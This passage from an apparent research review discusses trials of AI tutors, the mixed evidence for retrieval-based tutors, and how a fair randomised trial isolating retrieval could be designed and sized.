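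AI tutors can produce substantial learning in some settings. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Harvard in which, as Wright notes, physics students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and found that AI and expert human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The GRE covers well-documented material, so a strong model can probably teach it without a course corpus.

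### Separating the source from the teaching

The results for retrieval tutors alone are mixed. Grades fell in Maryland. *Interact More, Learn More?* reports a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course that found no significant difference between a retrieval tutor and conventional teaching. Wright cites a materials science course in which a retrieval chatbot improved learning. The study of NeuroBot TA tracked how students used the tutor but not how much they learned (Dartmouth).

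None of these trials isolates the source of the tutor's knowledge, because the groups also differed in other ways:

| Trial | What the tutor could draw on | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Retrieved course materials | The same course without the tutor | Access to any course tutor, and the instructor |
| Marketing course | Retrieved passages | Conventional teaching | Access to any AI tutor |
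| Bastani and co-authors | Correct solutions | An ordinary chatbot | Hints instead of answers |
| Asher and colleagues | The correct equation | Written explanations | Conversation, and time spent |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Notes on the misconception | A human tutor | Who wrote the messages |

Comparing a retrieval tutor with an unmodified chatbot wouldn't isolate the effect of retrieval either if the tutor also had its own teaching instructions. A fair test would give both groups the same model, instructions and interface, and switch retrieval on for only one group. The researchers would record how many answers were correct and how many were grounded, then test the students without AI. They should repeat the test some weeks later, because immediate results can mislead. Shapiro and Lindemann cite experiments in which rereading a text helped people remember more right afterwards, but practising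 recall helped them remember more in the long run.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs roughly

16 / d²

students. A difference of 0.24 SD, as in the fencing experiment, requires about 280 per group. But retrieval may change only a few answers in a hundred on a standard subject, so its effect on learning could be much smaller. For a difference of 0.05 SD, the trial would need 6,400 students per group. Low use would make this worse. If only 15% of students used the tutor, a benefit of 0.2 SD for each user would shrink to 0.03 SD for the whole class, and the trial would need almost 18,000 per group.

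Researchers could reduce these numbers by testing material that the model can't have learned in training, such as a lecturer's own definitions, because retrieval should make the most difference there. They could also copy Eedi's method of randomising each tutoring session. Every student would then have some sessions with retrieval and some without, and researchers could compare students' answers to the next question on the same topic to see which had helped more.
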